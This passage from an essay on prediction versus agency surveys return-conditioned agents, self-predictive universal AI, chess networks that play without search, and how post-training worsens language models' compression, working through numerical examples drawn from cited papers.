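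The share α causes trouble even without randomness, because long runs of good moves are rare. In another of the paper's examples, an agent's first move leads to one of two places. In one, a good move earns 1, but past agents made it only 10% of the time. In the other, a good move earns 0.5, and they made it half the time. The chance of a return of k falls like 0.1^k in the better place and 0.25^k in the worse one, so asking for any return possible in both favours the worse place. Only returns above H/2 point to the better one, and finding a single game with such a return takes on the order of 10^(H/2) games, or ten billion when H is 20 steps. A method that works with single moves needs only enough examples of each move.

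Such methods use dynamic programming, which computes a state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. This also lets them join parts of different games, which is known as stitching. Suppose some recorded journeys go from home to a crossroads and turn the wrong way, while others start elsewhere, pass the crossroads and reach the goal. Dynamic programming gives the crossroads a high value because of the successful journeys, and passes that value back to the road from home. A predictor conditioned on success has no successful journey from home to imitate. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that conditioning on return cannot in general achieve stitching, even with infinite data.

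Their benchmark results mostly fit the theory. Methods based on dynamic programming did better on most datasets, and by a wide margin in mazes where the recorded behaviour was very random. The Decision Transformer did better on a pen-handling task with only 25 human demonstrations, which were good but not optimal. Chen and colleagues' strong results are also consistent with the theory, because Atari games and the usual simulated robots are predictable or nearly so, as Paster and colleagues point out.

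Researchers are still working on the approach. *Decision Titan* (2026) gives return-conditioned models a long-term memory, and the 2026 textbook treats stitching as their central limitation. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) proposes guidance from Q-values, which estimate the return that follows an action. A search would use Q-values, as it would ESPER's averages, so this repair also reintroduces something that conditioning was meant to avoid.

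### Expecting to play badly later

Searching has a related weakness, which *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with a card game. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. The records come from players who chose at random.

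Those players won 1/4 of the games they opened with a diamond and 1/2 of the games they opened with a heart. Two-thirds of the winners therefore opened with a heart, so an agent conditioned on winning also opens with a heart two-thirds of the time. But this agent would never lose after opening with a diamond, because every recorded winner who opened with a diamond went on to play two more diamonds. In effect, the agent chooses its first card as if a random player would choose the rest. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence.

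The conditioned agent wins 2/3 of its games. A search that looks one step ahead wins only half. It always opens with a heart, because the predicted chance of winning is 1/2 after a heart and 1/4 after a diamond. A search through all three rounds plays three diamonds and always wins. All three agents use the same perfect predictor, so the difference comes entirely from how they use its forecasts.

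Douglas and colleagues propose retraining the predictor on its own games and again conditioning on winning. The odds of opening with a diamond double each time, so the probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5, and the share of wins rises from 2/3 to 3/4, 5/6 and 9/10. They prove that in games like this one, which end in success or failure, repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy. Retraining also solves the example in which past agents neglected the action that wins 90% of the time, raising that action's share from 10% to 50%, then 90%, then nearly 99%.

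Retraining does not help an agent that keeps asking for a return of 10 in the game with actions A and B. That agent never chooses B, so each new set of records contains only A games. Retraining works in this game only if one first converts the payoffs into chances of success, for example by counting a payoff of 5 as a win half the time. B then wins five times as often as A, and the odds of choosing B grow fivefold with every round. So repeated conditioning can replace a planner, but it requires new experience and a measure of success that rises in proportion to value. Post-training of language models, which can be interpreted as Bayesian conditioning, also often retrains a model on its own outputs. Douglas and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason post-training makes models more capable.

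### Treating one's own guesses as evidence

A predictor used as an agent can fail even when nobody asks it for an unlikely return. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two closed boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert is told which box holds the prize and always opens that box. The records include which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert was told.

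A predictor trained on these records gives each box a probability of 1/2, and after seeing the expert open one, it correctly predicts a prize with certainty. If the predictor has to choose, it picks a box at random, adds that choice to the history and again predicts a prize with certainty, but it will find a frog half the time. This happens because its own choice, unlike the expert's, carries no information about the prize.

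The correction is to treat the action as an intervention, that is, as a variable set from outside. If θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o the observation that follows, ordinary conditioning updates the probability of θ by

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a),

while treating the action as an intervention gives

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have acted this way, drops out. Each location therefore keeps its probability of 1/2 until the box is opened, and the probability of the prize also stays at 1/2.

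The error can reinforce itself. Ortega and colleagues also consider a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a predictor imitating this expert pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that arm 3 is best, compared with any one other arm, to a third of what they were. But if the predictor counts its own pull as the expert's, the pull multiplies those odds by six, so each losing pull doubles them overall.

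The predictor that conditioned on its own actions settled on a wrong arm in two of three runs of twenty pulls. In one run it pulled arm 3 nineteen times and won only five times. The version that treated its actions as interventions tried more arms early on and was mostly pulling the best one by the end of all three runs. Three runs are a small sample, but the arithmetic explains the difference. Douglas and colleagues describe a similar error in text, in which a language model guesses that "Maxwell" wrote a research paper and then treats its own sentence as evidence that Maxwell did.

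Ortega and colleagues say imitation is safe when no hidden factor influences both the expert's actions and what follows, because conditioning on an action then gives the same predictions as intervening on it. In the box example, showing the predictor where the prize is would be enough. The error should be negligible when the observations reveal nearly everything the expert knew, which they think is true in many practical domains.

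In other cases, applying the correction requires knowing what causes what, which the recorded sequences may not reveal. Ortega and colleagues show that an expert can teach this. The learner acts, the expert says what they would have done in the same situation, and training penalises the learner for giving that answer a low probability. This training is impossible in general with only a fixed set of recordings, because they don't show what would have followed the learner's own choices. Douglas and colleagues prove that retraining the predictor on its own actions also removes the delusion. After enough random picks, half the boxes in the records contain frogs, and the predictor gives the prize a probability of 1/2.

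A defender of the thesis can reply that this last remedy is only more prediction, on more suitable data. That seems right for the box example, since nothing has to be added to the predictor. But passively predicting other people's behaviour is not enough, because somebody still has to let the system act and record the results.

Ortega has since turned the correction into a theory of agents. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter had suggested, as a question for later work, treating an agent's actions as random variables and conditioning on them. Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, instead builds a Solomonoff-style mixture of programs that generate both actions and observations, and changes their weights only in response to observations. The agent samples its next action from the mixture, and its target is the action the world would have produced in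 its place, such as a demonstrator's next move. If the agent sometimes observes such moves and sometimes has to make them itself, it makes only finitely many large deviations from any computable target.

This agent has no reward or planner, so it comes closer than the others to being purely a predictor. But its aims come from whatever it imitates, and the guarantee covers how closely it will follow a pattern, not whether the pattern achieves anything. Ortega accepts this and regards reward maximisation as one of many patterns an agent can learn, not as the definition of purpose.

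An agent's own action can sometimes be good evidence, too. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* considers two identical copies of an AI system that must each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Since the copies run the same program, one copy's choice is excellent evidence of the other's, and an agent that uses this evidence cooperates. An agent that treats its choice as an intervention ignores this evidence and defects. Decision theorists disagree about which choice is rational. The example at least shows that the agent's mistake with the boxes was to treat its own action as an expert's. An accurate model of itself would also have prevented that mistake.

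### Self-AIXI

Self-AIXI is an attempt to replace most of AIXI's planning with such a model. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, give it two mixtures, one over possible environments and one over possible policies, including its own. It learns from the history what the world tends to do and what it tends to do itself. At each step it chooses

a_t = argmax_a Q(h, a),

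where h is the history so far and Q(h, a) is the expected future reward, with later rewards discounted, if the agent takes action a now and afterwards acts as its own policy mixture predicts. AIXI has a maximum at every future step, and Self-AIXI has just one, for the present step. Its choice is at least as good as what it expected of itself, and becomes part of the history from which it predicts its later choices. In this way small improvements can accumulate without a deep search. In small experiments, a practical approximation of Self-AIXI beat a comparable approximation of AIXI in three environments and equalled it in two.

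Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's if the mixtures include the true environment and the agent's own policy, and if the agent is "sensible off-policy". This last condition concerns the agent's shortfall, which is how far its prospects after an action fall below the best possible. On average, the shortfall after the action that makes it largest may be only slightly greater than the shortfall after the actions the agent actually takes. How much greater depends on how the agent discounts future rewards. If it values each reward 1% less for every step of delay, the limit is about 1% greater.

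The card game shows why a condition like this is needed. Suppose an agent plays it repeatedly and begins by predicting that it will choose its later cards at random. It values a diamond opening at 1/4 and a heart opening at 1/2, so it opens with a heart every time. It may therefore never get evidence that corrects its forecast of how it would play after a diamond, even though it would in fact play perfectly.

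Catt and colleagues conjectured that their condition would hold except in some exotic cases. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* disproves this with a counterexample built on a contrived reference machine, much like the one that keeps AIXI idle. Wyeth (2025) had independently indicated in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that convergence could fail. The counterexample applies to any agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead and relies on self-prediction after that. It is more damaging than the AIXI result in one respect, because these agents fail to find the best policy even according to their own mixture, while the idle AIXI does the best it can by that standard.

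The remedy is to make the agent explore. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, let Self-AIXI act at random with a small fixed probability, and prove that it then comes within a small margin of optimal performance, without assuming the condition about off-policy behaviour. In the card game, an agent that opened a diamond at random would see that it goes on to win. The agent never stops acting at random, so the margin depends on how often it does so. Its hypotheses must still include the truth, including the truth about itself, which is hard to arrange because its behaviour depends on those hypotheses. The known solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device.

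*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that Self-AIXI may also describe human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will follow. That is plausible, but people also think several steps ahead when a decision matters, which Self-AIXI never does.

Kim and Lee also introduce AIQI, an agent with no world model. It predicts the distribution of its own future returns for each action and takes the action with the highest average predicted return, except that it occasionally acts at random. They prove that it too comes within any chosen margin of optimal performance, if the truth is among its hypotheses and its settings are chosen to suit that margin.

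This guarantee applies to an agent that learns from its own behaviour. If AIQI learns from records of another agent's behaviour, it learns which actions were best for that agent, and Kim and Lee prove that it can then fail in environments where AIXI would succeed. In the card game, AIQI would learn from random players' records to open with a heart.

AIQI is about the closest that a reward-seeking agent with such a guarantee has come so far to a bare predictor. It still needs a reward to predict, a maximum over actions and a source of random choices. Without the random choices, Lattimore and Hutter's theorem would rule out such a guarantee across all computable environments.

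## How well can a system play if it was only trained to predict good moves?

Board games are a cleaner test of how far prediction can go than mazes or simulated robots. The rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and chess and Go involve no luck. Strong chess programs have traditionally estimated how good a position is and searched through many possible continuations. If a network trained only to predict good moves played well without searching, that would suggest that planning adds little once the predictions are good enough.

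Elo ratings measure playing strength. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of the time. Each group of opponents has its own scale, so the same program's rating can vary greatly from one group to another.

### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, collected 10 million human games from the website Lichess, containing about 530 million different positions. Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position and estimated the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and used about 24 years of total engine time. They then trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict which of 128 bands each estimate fell into. The largest network had 270 million parameters.

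The program chooses its moves by the one-step search described in the previous section, which doesn't search the opponent's replies, and uses the chance of winning as the return.

The largest network reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in 174 blitz games (games lasting a few minutes) against humans. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, only 1.3% of which started from a position in the training data, so it can't just have memorised the answers. But its rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because people resign lost games while programs play on, because the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and because programs punish mistakes more severely. Chess masters who reviewed the games found that a single tactical blunder per game could explain most of the losses to programs.

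The paper describes a rating of 2895 as grandmaster level. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the term "grandmaster" because online ratings run well above face-to-face ratings and nobody has tested these networks in slow games. Their caution seems right, but even a rating of 2299 against programs indicates strong play.

Ruoss and colleagues also compared three things a network could learn to predict, using small networks and a million games. The Elo columns show each of the other networks' lead over the one that predicts moves.

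| Prediction target | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move | Elo lead, same games | Elo lead, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning after each move (action value) | 83.3% | 63.0% | 492 | 252 |
| Chance of winning from each position (state value) | 77.5% | 58.5% | 257 | 264 |
| Stockfish's best move | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

When all three networks learned from the same games, the one trained on action values played best, mainly because each position supplies about 30 action values to learn from. With equal numbers of examples, it did no better than the network trained on state values. The network trained to predict the best move was still about 250 points behind. Ruoss and colleagues think this is because the best move alone carries less information than an estimate of how good it is. They suspect that training on the engine's full distribution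 over moves would largely close the gap.

The program receives only the current position, so it can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. The researchers added a check for this, but the program still can't plan ahead to avoid being forced into a repetition. In overwhelmingly winning positions, many moves fall into the top band, including both a checkmate in three moves and a checkmate in five, so the program can switch between plans and fail to win. To prevent this, the researchers gave the "searchless" player some help from search, but only when it was already winning. Stockfish chose the move whenever the program's top five moves all had an estimated chance of winning above 99% and Stockfish agreed.

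It also struggles with unfamiliar starting positions. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank, the smallest main network's rating fell from 2054 to 1539. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that the largest network also drops towards amateur level.

### Where the skill came from

Stockfish produced its estimates by searching, so the training data already contained the results of a huge amount of planning. The "amortized" in the paper's title refers to doing that work once and reusing it in every later game. Against programs on Lichess, however, Stockfish with the same 50 milliseconds per move had a rating of 2713, about 400 points above the network trained on its estimates. Ruoss and colleagues also say that this kind of training is unlikely to produce a player much better than its teacher.

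Stronger searchless networks have since appeared, but they also learn from searches. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network on self-play games by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that examined 600 positions per move. Their network scored 2374 when it played its top predicted move and 2466 when it compared the predicted results of all legal moves. Ruoss's largest network scored 2299 in the same tournament. In early experiments, networks trained on self-play games were equally strong whichever type of network had generated the games. Monroe and colleagues infer that the strength of the engine playing the games matters far more than the type of network it uses in its search.

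These networks have to generalise from what they learned rather than merely look up stored answers, because almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. Monroe and colleagues also cite evidence from 2024 that a Leela network had learned to look ahead internally. This ability seems to weaken the further ahead a network has to look. Without search, the Leela network that Miłosz and colleagues tested solved 99.9% of puzzles with a forced checkmate in one move, 92.6% of those in three and 58.0% of those in five.

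A predictor can play very well and can do some of the work of a search by itself. But its success doesn't show that planning was unnecessary, because the teacher had to plan to produce the examples.

### Outplaying the players it learned from

Human games contain no engine analysis, so they are a better test of what a network can learn from people alone. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes the Maia networks, which learned to predict the moves of online players. Each of the nine networks was trained on 12 million games from one band of ratings between 1100 and 1900. At their best they predicted between about 51% and 53% of moves, compared with at most 46% for Leela and 41% for Stockfish. They were also better at predicting blunders. Adding a search reduced their accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, presumably because the search steered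 them away from mistakes that people make. Monroe and colleagues' Maia-3 has since raised accuracy to 57.1%.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* that a network trained to imitate weak players can play better than those players. They trained networks on transcripts of Lichess games, keeping only players with ratings up to a fixed limit. The networks were not given the board, the players' ratings or the rules. Networks trained with limits of 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of around 1500, but a network trained with a limit of 1500 did not exceed that limit.

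The improvement depends on how the program draws moves from the network's probabilities. Suppose three players face a position with one good move. Each finds it 40% of the time and otherwise makes one particular mistake, which is different for each player. A predictor trained on all their games gives the good move a probability of 40% and each mistake 20%. If the program draws moves with these probabilities, it finds the good move 40% of the time, just like the players. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if each player is equally likely to have made any given move, such a program's expected reward is the average of the players' expected rewards, so it can never beat the best of them.

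Lowering the sampling temperature, τ, changes this. The program then draws moves from

P_τ(a) ∝ P(a)^(1/τ),

which makes likely moves still more likely. At a temperature of 1/2, the good move's probability rises from 40% to 57%, and as the temperature approaches zero it rises to 100%. In effect the players vote, and their different mistakes split the opposing vote. If all three had the same favourite mistake, the predictor would give that mistake 60%, and at a very low temperature the program would always make it.

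Diversity in the training games therefore matters, and Zhang and colleagues think a lack of it explains why the network with a rating limit of 1500 did not play better than the players it learned from. In common positions, those players' moves were less varied than weaker players' moves. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, while 1500-rated players may share more of their weaknesses.

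The gains mostly came from a few positions. For the network with a limit of 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Avoiding an occasional blunder would have this effect. Zhang and colleagues say they have shown only a "denoising of errors" and no novel abstract reasoning. A vote can't select a good move that hardly any of the players would choose.

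The better player in this experiment is worse at compressing the games it learned from. In the example, encoding the three players' moves takes an average of 1.92 bits per move with the original probabilities and 2.01 bits with the probabilities at a temperature of 1/2. As the temperature approaches zero, the number of bits needed to encode each mistake grows without limit.

### Better predictions of people, weaker play

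In Go, a program can play better even though its network predicts expert moves less accurately. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, and compared it with a program that used an identical network trained on human games. The human-trained network predicted 54.3% of professional players' moves, and the self-play network predicted 49.0%. Yet within its first 24 hours of training, the self-play program defeated the human-trained one. A larger self-play network, trained for 40 days, still predicted just 51.3% of the professionals' moves.

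Both programs used a search, so the comparison shows which network guides a search better, not which plays better alone. The networks also predicted who would win, and those predictions may have mattered as much as their move predictions. On professional games, the paper's results table gives the self-play network a smaller error in predicting the winner (0.177, against 0.207 for the network trained on human games), although a sentence in the text gives the opposite ranking. When training on human games, the researchers gave the error in predicting the winner only a hundredth of its usual weight, to avoid overfitting.

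A defender of prediction can point out that AlphaGo Zero's network was a predictor too. Leaving out a penalty on large weights, its training minimised

(z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a),

where z is the actual result of the game, v is the predicted result, p(a) is the predicted probability of move a, and π(a) is the probability the search gave that move. The second term is ordinary log loss. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, the network learns to predict those moves, and the next search starts from the improved network. Prediction is essential here, but the network gets better at Go because the search keeps supplying better moves to predict.

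That reply is good, and it shows what the 2017 result rules out. Predicting moves more accurately helps a system play better if the moves are good. But training a network to predict people's moves also rewards it for predicting their mistakes, and the training objective can't determine whose moves are worth predicting.

Even with a strong teacher, accuracy can be a poor guide to playing strength, because some errors do much more harm than others. In Ruoss and colleagues' comparison, the state-value network chose Stockfish's best move only 1.8 percentage points more often than the move-prediction network but was 257 Elo points stronger, presumably because its mistakes were less serious. Suppose a player makes 40 moves in a game and has a 1% chance of a losing blunder on each. About 67% of its games will contain no such blunder. If the chance rises to 3%, that share falls to about 30%, though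 overall accuracy has hardly changed.

Miłosz and colleagues point to another problem with copying a search. A move may be good for a player who can calculate the follow-up and bad for one who can't. In the earlier card game, for example, opening with a diamond was good only for a player who would choose the later cards well. A player without search also reaches different positions from those in its teacher's games. To address both problems, they trained the Leela network further on games it played against itself without search. The best version gained only about 17 Elo points, give or take 8, so these mismatches may not weaken this network much.

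Training the same network only on puzzles had a far larger effect. Its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing rating fell by 258 points. Puzzles are positions with a winning move to find, and most positions in a game aren't like that.

### What search still adds

Search still improves good predictors considerably. The table gives Elo ratings for the same programs with and without search. The ratings for AlphaZero and an older Leela network come from Ruoss and colleagues' 2024 tournament. AlphaZero is a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess. ChessLFM is a chess model tested in *CHSM8* (2026). Only the AlphaZero and Leela ratings are on the same scale.

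| Program | Top predicted move | Best predicted position after one move | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go, 2017) | 3,055 | not given | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| ChessLFM (chess) | 1,687 | not given | 2,001 |

Search made ChessLFM about 310 points stronger but made each move take 30 times as long. A better predictor can sometimes play as well without search. Two of the models introduced in *CHSM8* were about 50 to 70 points stronger than ChessLFM with search, while using a single pass through the network for each move. In the same tests, Maia-3 played without search and reached a rating of at least 2230 against Stockfish, although it had learned from human games. Maia-3 takes both players' ratings as inputs, so a user can ask for a strong player's move, which is another form of conditioning.

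Better prediction also makes search more effective. The full Leela engine gained over 100 Elo points when Monroe and colleagues put their network into it. Other researchers have tried to move the search into the network. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes a chess network that learns to look ahead internally, and finds that information about future moves still helps the network choose the next one.

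General language models have played chess much worse than networks trained specifically on it. In Ruoss and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model trained on text, was rated 1755 against programs on Lichess and solved 66.5% of the puzzles. This is remarkable for a model not built for chess, but newer models did not reliably improve on it. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested more than 50 language models and rated OpenAI's reasoning model o3, at its low setting, 758 against engines. The two rating scales differ, and the *LLM CHESS* benchmark also tests whether a model can follow instructions during a long conversation. In April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported no known language model that played at competition level by reasoning in words.

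Specialised training helps here as well. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on chess, and its performance came close to that of much larger reasoning models. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) describes language models trained both to guide an external search and to carry out a search in their own text. The gap between general language models and chess networks probably has much to do with their training data. Ordinary text contains many games and comments on games, but nothing like Stockfish's evaluation of every legal move in half a billion positions.

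## Why do language models tuned to be useful compress text worse?

Sharpening the probabilities of the chess networks trained on weak players' games made the networks play better but compress those games worse. Most of the language models people use have undergone a similar change. Post-training a base model on example answers, human preferences or rewards for correct solutions makes it far more useful, but usually worse at predicting ordinary text. If compression were the same as intelligence, a chatbot would usually be less intelligent than its base model.

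### Better answers, longer codes

*Information Capacity* uses a mixture of books, web pages, code and papers to compare models before and after post-training. The score of Seed-OSS-36B, an open model with 36 billion parameters, fell from 0.1763 to 0.1600 after post-training. By the paper's formula, the tuned version needs about 3.20 bits per token, compared with 2.61 for the base version, so the compressed text would be 22% larger. Newer models lost more than older ones, probably because their post-training is more elaborate.

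Post-training can even reverse the ranking of two models. The first row of the table below comes from *Information Capacity*, and the others come from *Float8@2bits* (2026), a paper on storing models in less memory.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Base version, mixed text (bits per token) | 2.82 | 2.75 |
| Tuned version, web text (bits per token) | 3.29 | 3.59 |
| Tuned version, Wikipedia (bits per token) | 2.76 | 3.11 |
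| Tuned version, average of four benchmarks | 64.4 | 70.8 |

The tuned Qwen model scores higher on the benchmarks although it compresses both kinds of text worse. Its tokens were about 3% longer on the mixed text, which is too little to explain gaps of 9% and 13%.

People also prefer tuned models. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), human raters graded answers to questions of literary and linguistic analysis, and the two base models came last. DeepSeek V3 Base earned 2.7% of the available marks, while Ministral 3 14B Instruct, a much smaller tuned model, earned 34.9%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the base models had different prompts and output limits. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3, and found that people preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from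 the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

This seems to conflict with the near-linear relation that Huang and colleagues found between compression and benchmark scores. A straight line predicted a model's average score with a typical error of about 3 percentage points. But they deliberately left out tuned models, because these are trained only to answer queries and no longer predict arbitrary text. They suggested that a base model's compression might still be related to the scores of its tuned version, and *Information Capacity* likewise calls pretraining loss a reliable precursor of a tuned model's performance. Compression measured before post-training may therefore remain a good measure of how promising a base model is, though not of how capable the tuned model has become.

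### What reward training aims at

Let p(x) be the probability that the base model writes a text x, q(x) the probability that the tuned model writes it, and r(x) the reward for it. Reward alone makes a poor objective. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a model that maximises it will write only the highest-scoring text, however many other good texts there are. Engineers therefore commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, and maximise

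J(q) = Σ_x q(x) r(x) − β Σ_x q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x)).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise, and β determines how much it counts. The best possible q turns out to be

q*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(x) = β ln(q*(x)/p(x)) + β ln Z. Putting this into J(q) makes the terms in p cancel, and leaves

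J(q) = β ln Z − β Σ_x q(x) ln(q(x)/q*(x)).

The first term does not depend on q. The second is another KL divergence, so J(q) is largest when q equals q*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for agents that act over many steps.

Suppose the base model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the second answer earns a reward, of 1. If exp(1/β) = 6, the new weights are 0.6, 1.8 and 0.1. Dividing them by their sum, 2.5, gives q* = (0.24, 0.72, 0.04). The expected reward rises from 0.30 to 0.72, but encoding answers drawn from p takes an average of 1.84 bits, up from 1.30.

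No predictor can encode the base model's own text in fewer bits than the base model, so any change to its probabilities has a cost there. Ordinary text comes from people, however, and its code length could go either way. The code length of a text x changes by

log2 Z − r(x)/(β ln 2) bits.

In the example, the rewarded answer takes 1.26 fewer bits to encode after tuning, and the other two take 1.32 more bits each. If people gave the rewarded answer more than 51% of the time, the tuned model would compress their answers better than the base model does. Reward training therefore raises log loss on ordinary text when that text earns too little reward, and most of what people write doesn't look like a helpful assistant's answer.

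Tuning should also make language models worse at predicting what people do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested how well language models predict the choices of 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Tuned models had higher log loss than their base versions in almost every comparison. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models tuned on instructions, but it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. It was largest in psycholinguistics and in reasoning, where people make characteristic mistakes that post-training discourages. The tuned models' top choices also matched people's less often. Overconfidence alone would not cause this, because it would leave the top choices unchanged.

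They also tested Centaur, a language model with further training on records of human choices. It predicted behaviour in new experiments better than its base model did. This suggests that models get worse at predicting people when they are trained towards something other than what people do, not because of further training in itself.

Training on example answers can have the same effect as reward training, because fitting a narrow set of examples also moves probability away from everything else. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports tests in which models had to produce random outputs with specified probabilities. The base models were already unreliable, and the tuned versions were worse in all three families tested. One of these families, Mistral, had by public accounts been tuned only on example answers.

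A tuned model's next-token probabilities describe what it is likely to say, which may differ from what it would forecast if asked, so they can be a poor guide to what it knows. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that tuned models do as well as their base versions or better on questions about real-world distributions, though all of them do poorly. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 shows that the base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, and that post-training made the match considerably worse.

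### Conditioning on approval

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula for q* as Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior and the reward as evidence. Suppose a reader approves of the second answer 60% of the time and of each of the others 10% of the time. Conditioning the base model on approval multiplies the second answer's probability by 0.6 and the others' by 0.1, and rescaling gives 0.24, 0.72 and 0.04, as before. On this view, the tuned model still predicts what a writer would have written, but given that the reader approved.

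A program could produce the same behaviour without changing the base model. It would draw answers from the model, keeping the second answer whenever it came up and each of the others one time in six. The answers it kept would again have probabilities of 0.24, 0.72 and 0.04, and it would need 2.4 drafts per answer on average. The base model would still encode text drawn from p in 1.30 bits. So being useful doesn't require worse compression, provided that something other than the model selects the answers.

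This reply seems right about the ideal case, and it makes the higher log loss a much weaker objection to the thesis. Anyone who knew the reward could recover p from q* by multiplying each probability by exp(−r(x)/β) and rescaling. But the evidence comes from outside the predictor, because p doesn't determine what the reader approves of or how large β should be, just as the ships' shared weather model didn't determine which way either should sail. Korbak and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning is a good framework for tuning language models, since reward without a penalty makes them degenerate while other methods of fitting a target distribution work well. The target distribution still depends on the reward, though. If every text earned the same reward, q* would equal p and post-training would change nothing.

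Training also only approximates the ideal. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its base. A model stopped this way may never reach q*, so the formula describes the direction of training better than its result.

### A different body of text

Another defence is that the tuned model still compresses well, but on a different body of text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) supports this with stories written by OLMo-2, an open language model, at successive stages of its training. The tuned version needed 0.63 more bits per token than the base version on stories by the base version, but 0.84 fewer on stories by the fully tuned version. Similarly, in the three-answer example, encoding answers drawn from q* takes 1.56 bits with p and 1.02 with q*.

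In *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024), Li, Shi and colleagues compared Llama 2 and OLMo models tuned on human feedback with their base versions. The tuned models were worse at predicting web pages and research papers, and even datasets of instructions and assistant conversations. They were still worse after the researchers trained both versions further on each collection. This suggests that actual post-training harms prediction more than the formula implies, or at least that the harm is not easy to undo.

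Tuned models predict better than base models mainly on their own text. That isn't much of an achievement by itself, since a model that always wrote "yes" would predict its own output perfectly. But Li and colleagues argue that it is useful to an agent, because a long answer is easier to plan if the model can predict what it will write later. When they sampled 100 answers to the same prompt from a tuned model, about a quarter shared a passage roughly a sentence long, and these passages tended to come in the same order, like the points of an outline. The tuned model's internal states also contained more information about the words it was about to write. A base model has to preserve the real uncertainty of human text, and a single incoherent word can derail its answer.

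They conclude that a model of limited size must trade prediction against action. This is true within a single context, where a model can't assign both p and q* to the same three answers. But it could use p when continuing a newspaper article and q* when answering a user, if it can tell the two situations apart. InstructGPT's developers did something like this. Their early reward-trained models did worse on some public tests, such as reading comprehension and translation, and mixing ordinary pretraining text back into the training greatly reduced these declines. Results for Seed-OSS also hint that a model can do both. Including synthetic instruction data in its pretraining improved some benchmark scores and lowered its score in *Information Capacity* only from 0.17633 to 0.17628.

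Post-training may also worsen compression less in larger models. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, measured the ratio of how surprising published short stories were to a model to how surprising its own continuations were. For stories from the *New Yorker*, post-training raised this ratio by 38% in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model but by only 8% in the 32-billion-parameter version. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small showed no significant increase. The ratio can rise because human stories become harder to predict or because the model's own continuations become easier to predict, so it is only indirect evidence about compression. The Qwen results also suggest that heavier post-training can outweigh any benefit of size.

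### Counting bits for a whole system

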